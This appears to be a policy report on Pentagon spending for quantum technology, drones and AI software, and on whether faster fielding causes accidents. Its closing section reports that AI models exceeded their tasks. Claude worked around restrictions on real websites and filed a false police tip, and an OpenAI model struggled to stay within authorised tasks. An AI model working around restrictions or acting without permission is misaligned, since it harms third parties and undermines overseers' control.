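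The loan should not be added to the research budget, because PsiQuantum has to meet conditions before it gets the money and then has to repay it. The cost to taxpayers could be far below $150 million, though it would be close to the full amount if the company failed. The $200 million is closer to ordinary spending, but the Pentagon did not say over how many years it would pay it out.

Even so, $200 million is a lot for this field. GAO found that all federal agencies together had spent about that much a year on quantum computing since FY2020, roughly a fifth of federal quantum research spending. Section 231 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would also give the initiative more influence over purchases, by requiring the Pentagon to set a policy for using DARPA's results when it develops or buys quantum computers.

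### Sensors

Quantum sensors are closer to use than quantum computers, but there is no public total for Pentagon spending on them. Most of the effort goes into making laboratory instruments work on a vehicle. DARPA's Robust Quantum Sensors programme, for example, is developing sensors that keep working despite vibration and stray magnetic fields, with tests planned on a helicopter. The Pentagon's innovation unit has a separate programme to test sensors for navigating without GPS and detecting magnetic anomalies. In 2025 the X-37B, an uncrewed military spaceplane, carried a quantum motion sensor into orbit for testing.

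Navigation is the best-known use of quantum sensors, though the Congressional Research Service also lists finding underground structures, nuclear materials and enemy radio emissions. Some of the research is civilian. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology demonstrated a chip-sized atomic beam clock that could keep accurate time where GPS is unavailable. Such a clock would be useful to missile and submarine designers, but its development does not count as defence spending.

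### The Inspector General's findings

*Evaluation of the DoD's Development and Implementation of Quantum Technologies*, a January 2026 advisory from the DoD Office of Inspector General, found that the Pentagon was not keeping track of what it wanted quantum computers for. The FY2021 NDAA had ordered the Army, Navy and Air Force to list technical problems that quantum computers might help solve within one to three years, and to update the list annually. The Pentagon's research office hired Carnegie Mellon University to do the first analysis, which came out in January 2022 and concluded that there were no such problems. According to the advisory, neither the research office nor the services ever updated the analysis.

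The Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon therefore could not be sure it was developing the quantum computing capabilities that would benefit it most, and that the United States risked falling behind its adversaries. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second seems overstated. The only completed list was empty, and an empty list in 2023 or 2024 would hardly have changed the race with China. Congress would, however, have had regular and sobering information about when its money might produce something useful.

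The research office agreed to start annual updates. The Army's laboratory, in its reply, cited a consensus among the Pentagon's quantum specialists that demonstrable data on quantum capabilities was still 10 to 15 years away. That would be 2036 at the earliest, three years after the date in DARPA's test. Companies in the benchmarking programme have good reason to be more optimistic, and their Stage C hardware should help show whether they or the specialists are right.

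The Inspector General had raised other concerns about the planning and coordination of the quantum programme in July 2025. GAO found similar weaknesses in the national quantum strategy in March 2026. The strategy includes current budgets but no future ones, has no measures of progress, and lists the agencies involved but not their responsibilities. It is hard to judge whether $500 million or $800 million a year is the right amount for the Pentagon because nobody has set out what the money should achieve and by when.

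### Where the $10 billion and $15 billion figures for China come from

American officials and companies often justify quantum spending by pointing to much larger Chinese sums. One such figure, $10 billion, goes back to 2017 reports on the cost of a planned National Laboratory for Quantum Information Sciences in China. John Prisco, then head of the encryption company Quantum Xchange, cited it to argue that China was spending ten times as much as the United States, according to Inside Quantum Technology, which noted that the number was disputed. Prisco was comparing the reported cost of one laboratory with a five-year American research programme of $1.2 billion. His company sold protection against the threat he was describing. Bloomberg still reported the laboratory's cost as $10 billion in 2026.

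The $15 billion figure, $15.3 billion before rounding, comes from the consulting firm McKinsey. *China's Quantum Ambition*, an article on the website PostQuantum.com, traces it to the 2022 edition of McKinsey's Quantum Technology Monitor, where it was labelled "announced government investments". An announcement is an even less reliable measure of spending than an American budget request, because it may cover many years, include money that other bodies are supposed to contribute, or never lead to a payment. McKinsey cautioned that data on Chinese start-ups were limited and thought actual investment was probably higher.

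Quantum.Security's summary of the PostQuantum.com article says McKinsey has not explained how it reached the total, and lists several think tanks and a congressional commission that have repeated it. According to The Wire China, the laboratory's $10 billion probably accounts for a good part of that total. If so, the two figures largely count the same money and depend on the same doubtful reports from 2017, though readers may take them as separate confirmation of a huge Chinese programme.

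Other estimates are much lower. Quantum.Security reports that a senior Chinese quantum physicist considers the $15.3 billion figure inflated three to four times, which would put the true amount between $3.8 billion and $5.1 billion. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, cited McKinsey's figure but acknowledged that China might have invested only $4 billion. Optics & Photonics News' *Global Quantum Funding* (2024) marks China's total as disputed and gives a high and a low estimate. The lower figures are no better documented than the $15.3 billion, but the disagreement means that little can be safely concluded from the higher figure.

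The American side of the usual comparison is also wrong. McKinsey's *Betting big on quantum* puts China's commitment at eight times the $1.9 billion pledged by the United States. But federal agencies had already reported spending $2.0 billion between FY2019 and FY2021, and the total was about $5.1 billion by the end of FY2024. China's $15.3 billion would be three times that. If the Chinese physicist is right, the two governments have spent similar amounts, although the Chinese figure has no clear start date.

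CSIS's *Quick Take* applies a different correction, citing an estimate that China's announced investments are only about 60 per cent effective. That would reduce $15.3 billion to about $9.2 billion, still ahead of any other single country. But this correction accounts for how well China uses its money and does not establish whether it spent the $15.3 billion.

None of these figures measures military spending. Chinese quantum research takes place mainly in universities, state laboratories and companies, and military-civil fusion makes it hard to separate their civilian work from their work for the PLA. China's government has probably committed at least several billion dollars to quantum technology of all kinds. The $15.3 billion figure is not comparable with the Pentagon's $593.7 million, because it covers many years of announcements for a whole country rather than one year of one department's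 budget.

### China's new plan and state funds

Future Chinese spending is also hard to add up. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan name quantum technology as one of several industries that should become new sources of growth, along with nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces, but set no budget for it. In March 2025 the government also announced a venture capital fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion at the time) over 20 years. Quantum technology is one of the fund's priorities, but so are AI and hydrogen storage, and much of the money is supposed to come from local governments and private investors. Counting the full trillion yuan as quantum spending would repeat the mistake behind the $15.3 billion figure on a larger scale.

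State support also reaches companies through sales. Damien Bérubé, a researcher at the American think tank SCSP, argues in *China's State-Backed Quantum Ecosystem* that state-backed customers and subsidies keep Chinese quantum firms going before there is a commercial market for their products. One of them, Origin Quantum, is preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $1 billion. That figure reflects what investors might think the company is worth, so it is a poor measure of how much the government has put in.

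The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, expects Beijing to keep spending heavily on quantum technology and to over-invest in infrastructure for the approaches it prefers. It also warns that China keeps most of its quantum research secret while publicising breakthroughs that outsiders often cannot verify. American planners could therefore overestimate or underestimate China's progress. Better spending figures would only partly solve that problem, because a costly laboratory can still fail to produce a working machine.

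## Whether more money brings faster deployment

The adoption-capacity theory of Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, helps predict when money will speed up the fielding of a new weapon. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argued that a military innovation spreads according to its cost and how much an organisation must change to use it, and that armed forces differ in their capacity to pay and to change. The cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Horowitz expected organisations to change more easily if they spend money on experiments and have not had decades to settle into fixed habits.

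Few navies have managed to operate aircraft carriers, because they have to buy a very expensive ship and then learn to run an airfield at sea. Nuclear weapons are also expensive but require less reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, and several newer groups adopted it, but long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not.

If the theory also holds within a single defence ministry, extra money will speed up fielding only where cost is the main obstacle. Small attack drones are cheap, but ordinary infantry units need pilots, practice ranges, new tactics and a steady supply of replacements to use them well, so even a modest budget could buy more drones than units are ready for. Planning software costs little for each additional user. It should spread quickly if officers do the same job on a new screen, and more slowly if it changes who makes a decision. Money should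 matter most for government-owned data centres, which are extremely expensive but require little change in how people work because they use them over an existing network.

Horowitz's theory is about how innovations spread between countries and armed groups over decades, so it doesn't readily apply to programmes that last two or three years. The Pentagon's recent record still provides a rough test of it.

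### Replicator and DAWG

Under Replicator, the Pentagon aimed to deliver thousands of drones and uncrewed boats to units by August 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programmes in FY2023, secured $200 million for FY2024 and requested $500 million for FY2025, a total of $1.0 billion if it received everything. DefenseScoop (2025) cites several current and former officials who said hundreds had been delivered by the deadline. The exact figure is secret, according to The Washington Times (2025).

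Officials familiar with the programme told MeriTalk that thousands more drones were on contract. Some of those may have reached units since. But Replicator's purpose was to show that the Pentagon could field drones in two years, and it missed that target by a wide margin.

Uncertain funding may have contributed. Three months after the launch, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) still described the money as uncertain. But the programme also suffered from software failures, unreliable hardware and manufacturing delays, according to radio station WJBC's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. A larger budget alone would not have fixed these problems.

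In 2025 DAWG took over Replicator's drones and boats, while Replicator's later counter-drone work went to Joint Interagency Task Force 401. Besides its $225.9 million in regular funding for FY2026, DAWG was due to get $500 million of the 2025 reconciliation money to prevent delays in drone deliveries, according to Defense One (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that it had less than two years to deliver. Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026) reports that the director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, warned that DAWG would lose momentum "if we don't get something" from the FY2027 budget. Marks also told a conference in September 2026 that all of DAWG's systems are classified. Without a public target or delivery count, nobody outside the government can check DAWG's progress or tell whether more money has sped up deployment.

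### The Drone Dominance purchases

The Drone Dominance Program has a much better public record. It shares its name with the $53.6 billion initiative in the FY2027 request, but it is far smaller, and the 2025 reconciliation law has already funded it. Its manager, Travis Metz, said in March 2026 that he had $1.1 billion to spend over 18 months (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). Every six months, soldiers and marines test competing drones in a contest called a Gauntlet, and the Pentagon orders from the winners at a price announced in advance. The programme aims to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028, according to written testimony from its senior adviser (West, 2026).

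Companies that won the first Gauntlet had to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. By 25 August, more than five months later, 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on order had arrived, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026), based on the programme's tracker. Only three of the 11 companies had finished, and the Pentagon had not yet formally accepted the drones from one of them. Metz had told senators in March to expect 30,000 drones within five months.

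A shortage of money does not explain the delay. At the first round's price of $5,000 each, all 22,320 drones would cost about $112 million, a tenth of the programme's budget. The full $1.1 billion would buy 220,000 drones at that price, which Metz hopes to bring below $2,000. But deliveries averaged only about 2,400 a month. To have 200,000 drones by January 2028, the Pentagon would need to receive nearly 12,000 a month from September 2026. Metz expected Ukraine to build about 500,000 a month this year. At that rate, the first round's deliveries were less than a day of Ukrainian production.

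The drones are improving quickly. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 per cent of them flew 10 km, while in the second, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 km, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the new winners. Adding the 30,000 that Metz originally announced brings the total to about 90,000, so other programmes would have to supply most of the "hundreds of thousands" that Hegseth promised for this year.

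### Maven and the chatbots

Software has spread much faster. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that in May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract to bring the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five commands. By September 2026 the system had more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The number of users had grown more than tenfold, while the contract's ceiling had risen less than threefold, to nearly $1.3 billion, as of the last announced increase in 2025. This fits the prediction that adding users costs little.

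Maven also replaced older systems, "six, eight, ten" of them by the Pentagon AI chief's count, according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Officers who lose their old software have little choice but to learn Maven. In March 2026 Reuters reported on a memo that would make Maven a permanent programme with long-term funding, as iGuRu.gr's *Maven Smart System στο οπλοστάσιο των ΗΠΑ* (2026) recounts. The software was already in wide use by then, so much of its growth came before the promise of steady money and cannot have resulted from it.

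General-purpose chatbots spread even faster. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a Google model, offered it to about three million people, and reported more than a million users about two months later. It has not published the platform's total cost, and the $800 million ceiling on its agreements with four AI companies is a poor estimate of that cost. The Pentagon aimed to give its whole workforce access, which is a much easier target to meet than one for trained drone units.

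These user numbers overstate how much the software is used in military work. Someone who logs in once to shorten an email counts as a user, and an officer with a Maven account may still plan operations the old way. The theory predicts that working habits will change more slowly than the number of accounts grows, but the Pentagon has published no data that would test this.

### What slows fielding when there is money

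For small drones, the worst shortage is in parts. American law bars the Pentagon from buying drones that contain certain critical components from China, and manufacturers elsewhere do not make enough motors, batteries, sensors and computer chips to replace them. Senator Jeanne Shaheen told the March hearing that only one American company, ePropelled in New Hampshire, makes drone motors. Metz acknowledged that the company could not yet make them in large numbers.

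These shortages complicate Horowitz's theory, which would class small drones as cheap because civilian industry makes most of their parts. Small drones are cheap for Ukraine, which still relies heavily on Chinese parts. But Chinese companies hold more than 90 per cent of the world market for small civilian drones, according to Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman. Congress shut them out for security reasons, since Beijing could cut off supplies in a crisis or tamper with the software, but the ban makes the same drone slower and more expensive to build in the United States.

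More money can help here if it goes to factories. West told senators that large orders would expose weak points in the supply chain, so that the Pentagon's lending offices could act on them. The Office of Strategic Capital has since lent $800 million, about seven times the value of the first drone order, to Performance Drone Works, an Alabama company, to make components. But producing motors will take time, and a bigger drone budget in the meantime would mostly add to the backlog of orders.

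Training is the next obstacle. Marks visited a special forces exercise in Alabama where soldiers were using six to eight kinds of drone, each requiring different skills. The soldiers wanted the Pentagon to choose one or two. Drone Dominance makes this harder because it buys from many companies at once to build up the industry. The pilots who tested drones at the first Gauntlet had only two hours of training on each model, but they were experienced operators. West said the services would have to set up schools and training hubs to absorb the new supply.

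Metz estimated that proper training would also use up hundreds of thousands of drones a year, and he expected units to use most of the first deliveries in exercises within months. The Pentagon could therefore meet its target of buying 200,000 drones and still have only a small stockpile for a war.

Hegseth wants to address some of these problems by creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star general or admiral, by October 2027. An internal memo has now set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Horowitz's theory partly supports this plan, since a new organisation has fewer old habits to protect. But the command will need experienced staff, and may temporarily take them from the units that are trying to learn.

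Drones also depend on networks. An enemy can jam the radio link between pilot and drone, so companies are trying alternatives such as a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone, or software that guides it over the last 100 metres. Ukrainian manufacturers revise their designs about every two weeks, Shaheen said, while the Pentagon holds its competitions every six months. Metz replied that the software inside American drones could change nightly or weekly. Those updates help only if they reach units in the field. When Senator Jack Reed asked how the Pentagon would connect large numbers of drones to its command systems, Metz said the subject was too big to cover in the 28 seconds he had left.

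Contracting rules and late budgets also cause delays. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, warned Congress in 2023 that the Pentagon could meet Replicator's deadlines only by working outside its normal buying rules. GAO found that when an appropriation arrives well into the fiscal year, contracting offices may lack the capacity to award all the contracts in time, and suppliers may not be able to finish the work.

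Hegseth conceded in June 2026 that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale". His memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), created a single office for most drones and counter-drone systems and put DAWG under it. West now heads the office, which can tell the services' contracting staff to put drones first and is exempt from hiring freezes. The office also decides when a drone is ready for mass production, so the people responsible for speed will also judge whether a design is good enough.

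### The squeeze on operating money

The Pentagon pays for most command software out of operation and maintenance accounts, which also cover fuel, repairs and training. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) argues that the 2026 war with Iran drained those accounts. By May the Pentagon put the cost of operations in Iran at $29 billion and admitted that the figure was incomplete. CSIS later estimated it at $34 billion to $42 billion. The head of the Navy said he was already cutting exercises, flying hours and instruction for recruits.

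Lackey discloses that his firm, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to military commands and would gain from the extra funding he wants. His account of the general budget squeeze relies on public testimony and is convincing. He is also right that the emergency request the White House sent to Congress in June had no line for AI software. It sought $67.1 billion for defence, including $17.3 billion for operations, $21 billion for munitions and $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail on what that $5.1 billion would buy.

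But Lackey does not name a command that cancelled or postponed an AI purchase because of the war. Maven passed 100,000 users that year, and a large expansion of the Marine Corps' licences took effect on 1 October, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). That was the first day of the new fiscal year, so the Marines may have been waiting for new operating money, which would fit Lackey's argument, or the licences may simply have come up for renewal. The squeeze probably hurt smaller suppliers more than Palantir. It may also have slowed the fielding of drones, since the same accounts pay for the exercises in which soldiers learn to use them.

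### What speeds fielding without new money

Commercial models are the cheapest way to deploy AI faster. When a company releases a better one, the Pentagon can offer it to everyone on GenAI.mil without starting a new development programme. This works well for writing and research but less well for recognising tanks or Chinese warships, because civilian developers have few military sensor images of them.

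The Pentagon can also take money from older weapons. In June, Emil Michael said that if the reconciliation bill failed, the Pentagon would consider how many expensive traditional weapons it was "willing to sacrifice" for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Replicator's first $300 million request was for this kind of shift. Sums of that size can buy many small drones. At $5,000 per drone, the first two rounds of Drone Dominance would cost at most about $450 million, less than a quarter of the price of a $2 billion warship. But shifting tens of billions would mean cancelling major programmes, which members of Congress often defend because of the jobs in their districts.

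War creates an urgency to deploy weapons that funding alone does not. At the start of the Iran war, American forces used one-way attack drones in combat for the first time, firing the LUCAS, a copy of Iran's Shahed-136. In November the Pentagon announced that West's office had delivered more than 25,000 systems during 2026 to Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. More than 24,000 of these were defences against drones, about 1,300 were attack drones, and just over 100 were uncrewed boats and underwater craft, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The office was about four months old, so other parts of the Pentagon must have begun much of this work.

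These deliveries cost about $782 million, less than Replicator would have received if Congress had met all its requests. Commanders in the Middle East were under attack from drones and knew exactly what they needed, while Replicator was preparing for a war with China that might never happen. Such demand also pulls production away from other plans. By late August, Perennial Autonomy had delivered none of its order from the first Drone Dominance round, but it had sent large numbers of other drones directly to American units. It may have delivered none of the order for administrative reasons, because it had replaced another winner.

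### Speed and obstacles in the PLA

Many of the PLA procurement requests that Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul studied call for a prototype within three to six months. The PLA uses these short deadlines to run many fairly cheap experiments and expects small improvements to add up, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarises an article by the same researchers. A prototype still has to pass testing, go into production and reach trained units, and the requests do not show how often that happens.

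China has a clear advantage in manufacturing, and the PLA's main obstacles to faster deployment lie in other areas. The motors and batteries that American drone makers struggle to find come mainly from Chinese factories, so the PLA should be able to turn money into small drones faster than the Pentagon can.

Corruption can slow deliveries to China's military even while the defence budget rises. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had earlier run the department that buys the PLA's equipment, for taking and giving bribes. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, then the most senior officer under Xi. SIPRI reported that the arms revenues of China's largest weapons companies fell by 10 per cent in 2024 and blamed corruption cases that had led officials to postpone or cancel major contracts. China's official defence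 budget still grew that year. The purges may improve procurement in the long run, but for now an official who signs an unusual contract with a new supplier probably takes a personal risk.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The restrictions matter most for training large models and running them for many users at once. A drone that recognises vehicles can use a much simpler chip, so the restrictions should slow Chinese planning software more than Chinese drones.

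The PLA has not fought a major war since China invaded Vietnam in 1979. It therefore has few officers who know what a commander needs in battle, and it lacks much of the data for training military AI, such as images of foreign equipment and the signals of enemy radars. Money can pay for more exercises and simulations to fill some of the gap, but these will reproduce any mistaken ideas their designers have about an American opponent.

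Central control could speed up deployment or slow it down. Ukrainian drone units improve quickly because soldiers at the front experiment and tell manufacturers what failed. That is harder in an army whose leaders distrust their own chain of command, which is how Bresnick and his colleagues describe the PLA. But the same distrust gives those leaders a reason to want software that advises commanders or makes up for inexperienced officers. The PLA may therefore adopt decision software before its organisation seems ready for it, while small units take longer to learn to use drones well.

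### Where money is the limit

Of the systems the Pentagon wants, government-owned computing depends most on money. Millions of people can already use AI over the Pentagon's networks, and moving it to another data centre would make little difference to them. The House and Senate's regular spending bills each provide at most a small part of the $46.0 billion requested. Michael conceded in June that without the reconciliation package the Pentagon could not buy as much computing or build it as fast. If Congress provided the full amount, the supply of chips and electricity might become the limit.

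Money probably also limits the number of larger drones and boats the Pentagon can field in the Pacific. Metz told senators that the distances there rule out many of the small drones he is buying, and Marks said that the region needs machines with a much longer range. West could not name a source when Wicker asked where the money for the next size up would come from. The larger machines cost far more than $5,000 each, so DAWG could buy far fewer of them with a budget of $1 billion than with one of $54.6 billion. The size of the budget would matter less if the designs were still as unreliable as some of Replicator's.

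The United States already has more money for small drones than its suppliers can turn into deliveries. The next billion dollars would speed deployment more if spent on motor factories and training schools than on another order for drones. The effect of more money on planning software is harder to judge. A shortage of operating funds may limit its deployment when a war is using up the budget, but at other times persuading headquarters staffs to change how they work is harder than finding the money.

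## Whether faster deployment causes more accidents

Deploying military AI faster will probably cause more accidents in total, because the number of systems in use is likely to grow faster than their reliability improves. It is harder to tell whether each use will become more dangerous. There is no public accident rate for military AI, so the evidence has to come from arithmetic, older weapons and a few recent failures.

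### How accidents grow with use

The number of accidents to expect in a year is the product of three numbers:

expected accidents = systems in use × uses per system × failure rate per use

A larger drone fleet can have more accidents even if each flight becomes safer. Suppose a force has 1,000 drones and flies each of them 100 times a year, and one flight in 10,000 ends in an accident. It should expect 10 accidents a year. If the force expands to 10,000 drones and better software halves the accident rate to one in 20,000, it should expect 10,000 × 100 × 1/20,000, or 50 accidents a year. To keep the number at 10, the accident rate would have to fall tenfold, to one in 100,000.

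Hegseth could therefore be right that better software makes fewer mistakes, even if his critics are right that faster fielding means more accidents. Fifty accidents may be an improvement if the new drones take over flights on which human pilots would have made more mistakes, but all 50 are additional if the drones fly missions that nobody flew before.

Faster deployment can raise or lower the failure rate. Engineers have less time to find faults before a system enters service, but daily use then exposes faults that tests missed. Both effects occurred with the Predator, a remotely piloted drone. In October 2001 the Pentagon's test office judged it neither effective nor suitable for operations, but the Air Force still used it heavily in Afghanistan. The Washington Post reported in 2014 that more than 400 large American military drones had crashed in major accidents since 2001. By then the Predator's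 accident rate per flight hour had fallen by more than half, according to Air Force figures, but the fleet was flying far more.

Fielding the Predator early looks defensible, because the Post found that nobody had died in those crashes and commanders kept asking for more of the drones. But a Predator crash usually destroyed only the drone, while a weapon that picks its own targets can also attack the wrong people.

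An average accident rate also doesn't show whether accidents happen close together. Pilots mostly make mistakes one at a time, but 10,000 drones running the same software share its flaws, so an unusual signal or a bad update could make many of them fail at once. Fifty accidents in one day would be much harder to contain than one a week for a year, although the totals are about the same.

### What a clean test record can prove

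If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Thirty flights without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below one in ten. Showing that it is probably below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 flights without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails. Even one in 10,000 is a high rate for a large fleet. If the Pentagon bought the 200,000 small drones it wants and flew each one ten times, it could expect 200 failures.

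The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use. Thirty thousand flights over a desert range in good weather are weak evidence of how a system will perform in snow, smoke or jamming. An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for conditions that testers left out, and might, for example, paint vehicles to confuse recognition software.

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Strictly speaking, an update resets the count of failure-free tests to zero, because those tests were of the old version. If drone software changes every night, as Metz told senators it could, nobody can fly 30,000 tests between versions. Engineers can rerun earlier tests automatically and try the new version in simulation. This catches many faults, but only of kinds that somebody thought to test for.

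Because of these limits, no affordable test programme could show that a system is free of very rare failures. This weakens both the simple demand to test everything before fielding it and the claim that a system is safe because it passed its tests. A force can still limit the damage from failures it cannot rule out, for instance by confining a drone to a small area, setting a time after which it shuts down, or keeping an operator who can call off an attack.

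### A model of competitors who cut safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used game theory to model how much safety teams would sacrifice to be the first to build a very powerful AI. They suggested that the model could also apply to other technology races.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

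In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ*/(*en*) is more than 1, they take full precautions.

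The table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster, using the paper's formulas with *µ* set to 1. At that value, the gap between the most and least capable teams matters as much as the gap between full precautions and none.

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
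| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Hostility raises the risk, and in these examples so does adding competitors. The risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to take more risks. Washington and Beijing each know a good deal about their own forces, so the last two columns are closer to their situation. With moderate enmity, the risk is lower if both sides know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own, which is a modest argument for openness.

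The model fits drones and targeting software poorly. It assumes a single race with one winner, but a country that fields a drone second still has the drone. It also assumes that a disaster ruins everyone, whereas most military accidents do limited damage. It treats precautions only as a delay, although some testing helps a competitor win because a weapon that jams or misses gives no advantage. The model also has no regulator. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller version could include uncertain knowledge, unequal hostility and gradual moves by each side.

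Budgets don't appear in the model either. Spending would make the race safer if it bought skill, which raises *µ*, and more dangerous if it convinced each side of the other's hostility, which raises *e*. So the model can't show that higher spending causes accidents. But it does explain why sensible officials might accept a risk they would refuse if they had no rival, as Hegseth did when he told commanders that moving too slowly was worse than imperfect alignment.

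### Accidents with known causes

The British inquiry into one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the loss of a Tornado jet, found that the Patriot had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The software's classification criteria were very broad because they had to cover many different missiles. The jet's identification signal was probably not working, the battery had no link to the wider air-defence network, and its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

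Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the operators saw a false track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. Their commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not give an order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance and noted that about 60 batteries had operated amid 41,000 allied flights, which created millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Two fatal errors among millions of encounters is a rate of less than one in a million. By the rule of three, testers would have needed about three million trials without an error to show that the rate was that low.

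Yet testing could have helped. The board found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in training exercises before the war, and nobody had fixed it. It also found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. A rush to field the Patriot does not explain the deaths, because it had been in service for nearly two decades. But the deaths show that an operator is a weak safeguard when he or she has a minute to decide and has been trained to trust the software.

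Recent trouble with drone boats is more closely connected to haste. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the incidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software.

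In a separate Navy exercise that year, more than a dozen boats using software from Anduril rejected their commands and stopped, according to The Wall Street Journal. Stopping was their fail-safe, but it left them drifting in the path of other vessels. An average accident rate hides this kind of shared failure, in which many boats fail at once.

The Navy was trying to field such boats quickly, and hurriedly combining software and hulls from different companies is a likely cause of faults like these. But the faults appeared in tests and exercises, which are meant to find them. They are evidence that the technology was immature, and would suggest recklessness only if the Navy sent the boats to operational units without fixing the faults.

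Less is known about the role of AI in targeting during the 2026 war with Iran. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, confirmed his forces were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data in seconds, and said people made the final decisions on what to strike. Much of the public argument has been about a strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war. Iranian officials said the strike killed well over 100 people, many of them children.

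The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers had used outdated intelligence on the building, which had once been part of the military base next door. Officials told the newspaper that human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

The strike is therefore not an established case of AI failure. Faster software could still make this kind of error more common. If the same number of staff have to check ten times as many targets in a day, they have a tenth of the time for each and are less likely to notice that a database entry is years old.

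### AI models that exceed their tasks

In 2026 AI companies reported a newer kind of failure, in which a model completes part of a task by doing something it had no permission to do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

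Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that month that in one case a Claude model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident.

OpenAI shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) said the model's problems included difficulty staying within authorised tasks. The White House had already been working with companies on secret safety measures, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (Tucker, 2026), and lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

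None of these cases was a military accident, and OpenAI's decision shows that a company can catch a problem before release. The cases matter to the Pentagon because it buys models from the same companies. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to deploy AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, "at scale and speed", though under new security standards. An agent with access to supply or planning systems could do serious damage by working around a restriction. Ordinary tests may miss such behavior, because a more capable model can find workarounds that its testers did not think of.

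### When automation prevents errors

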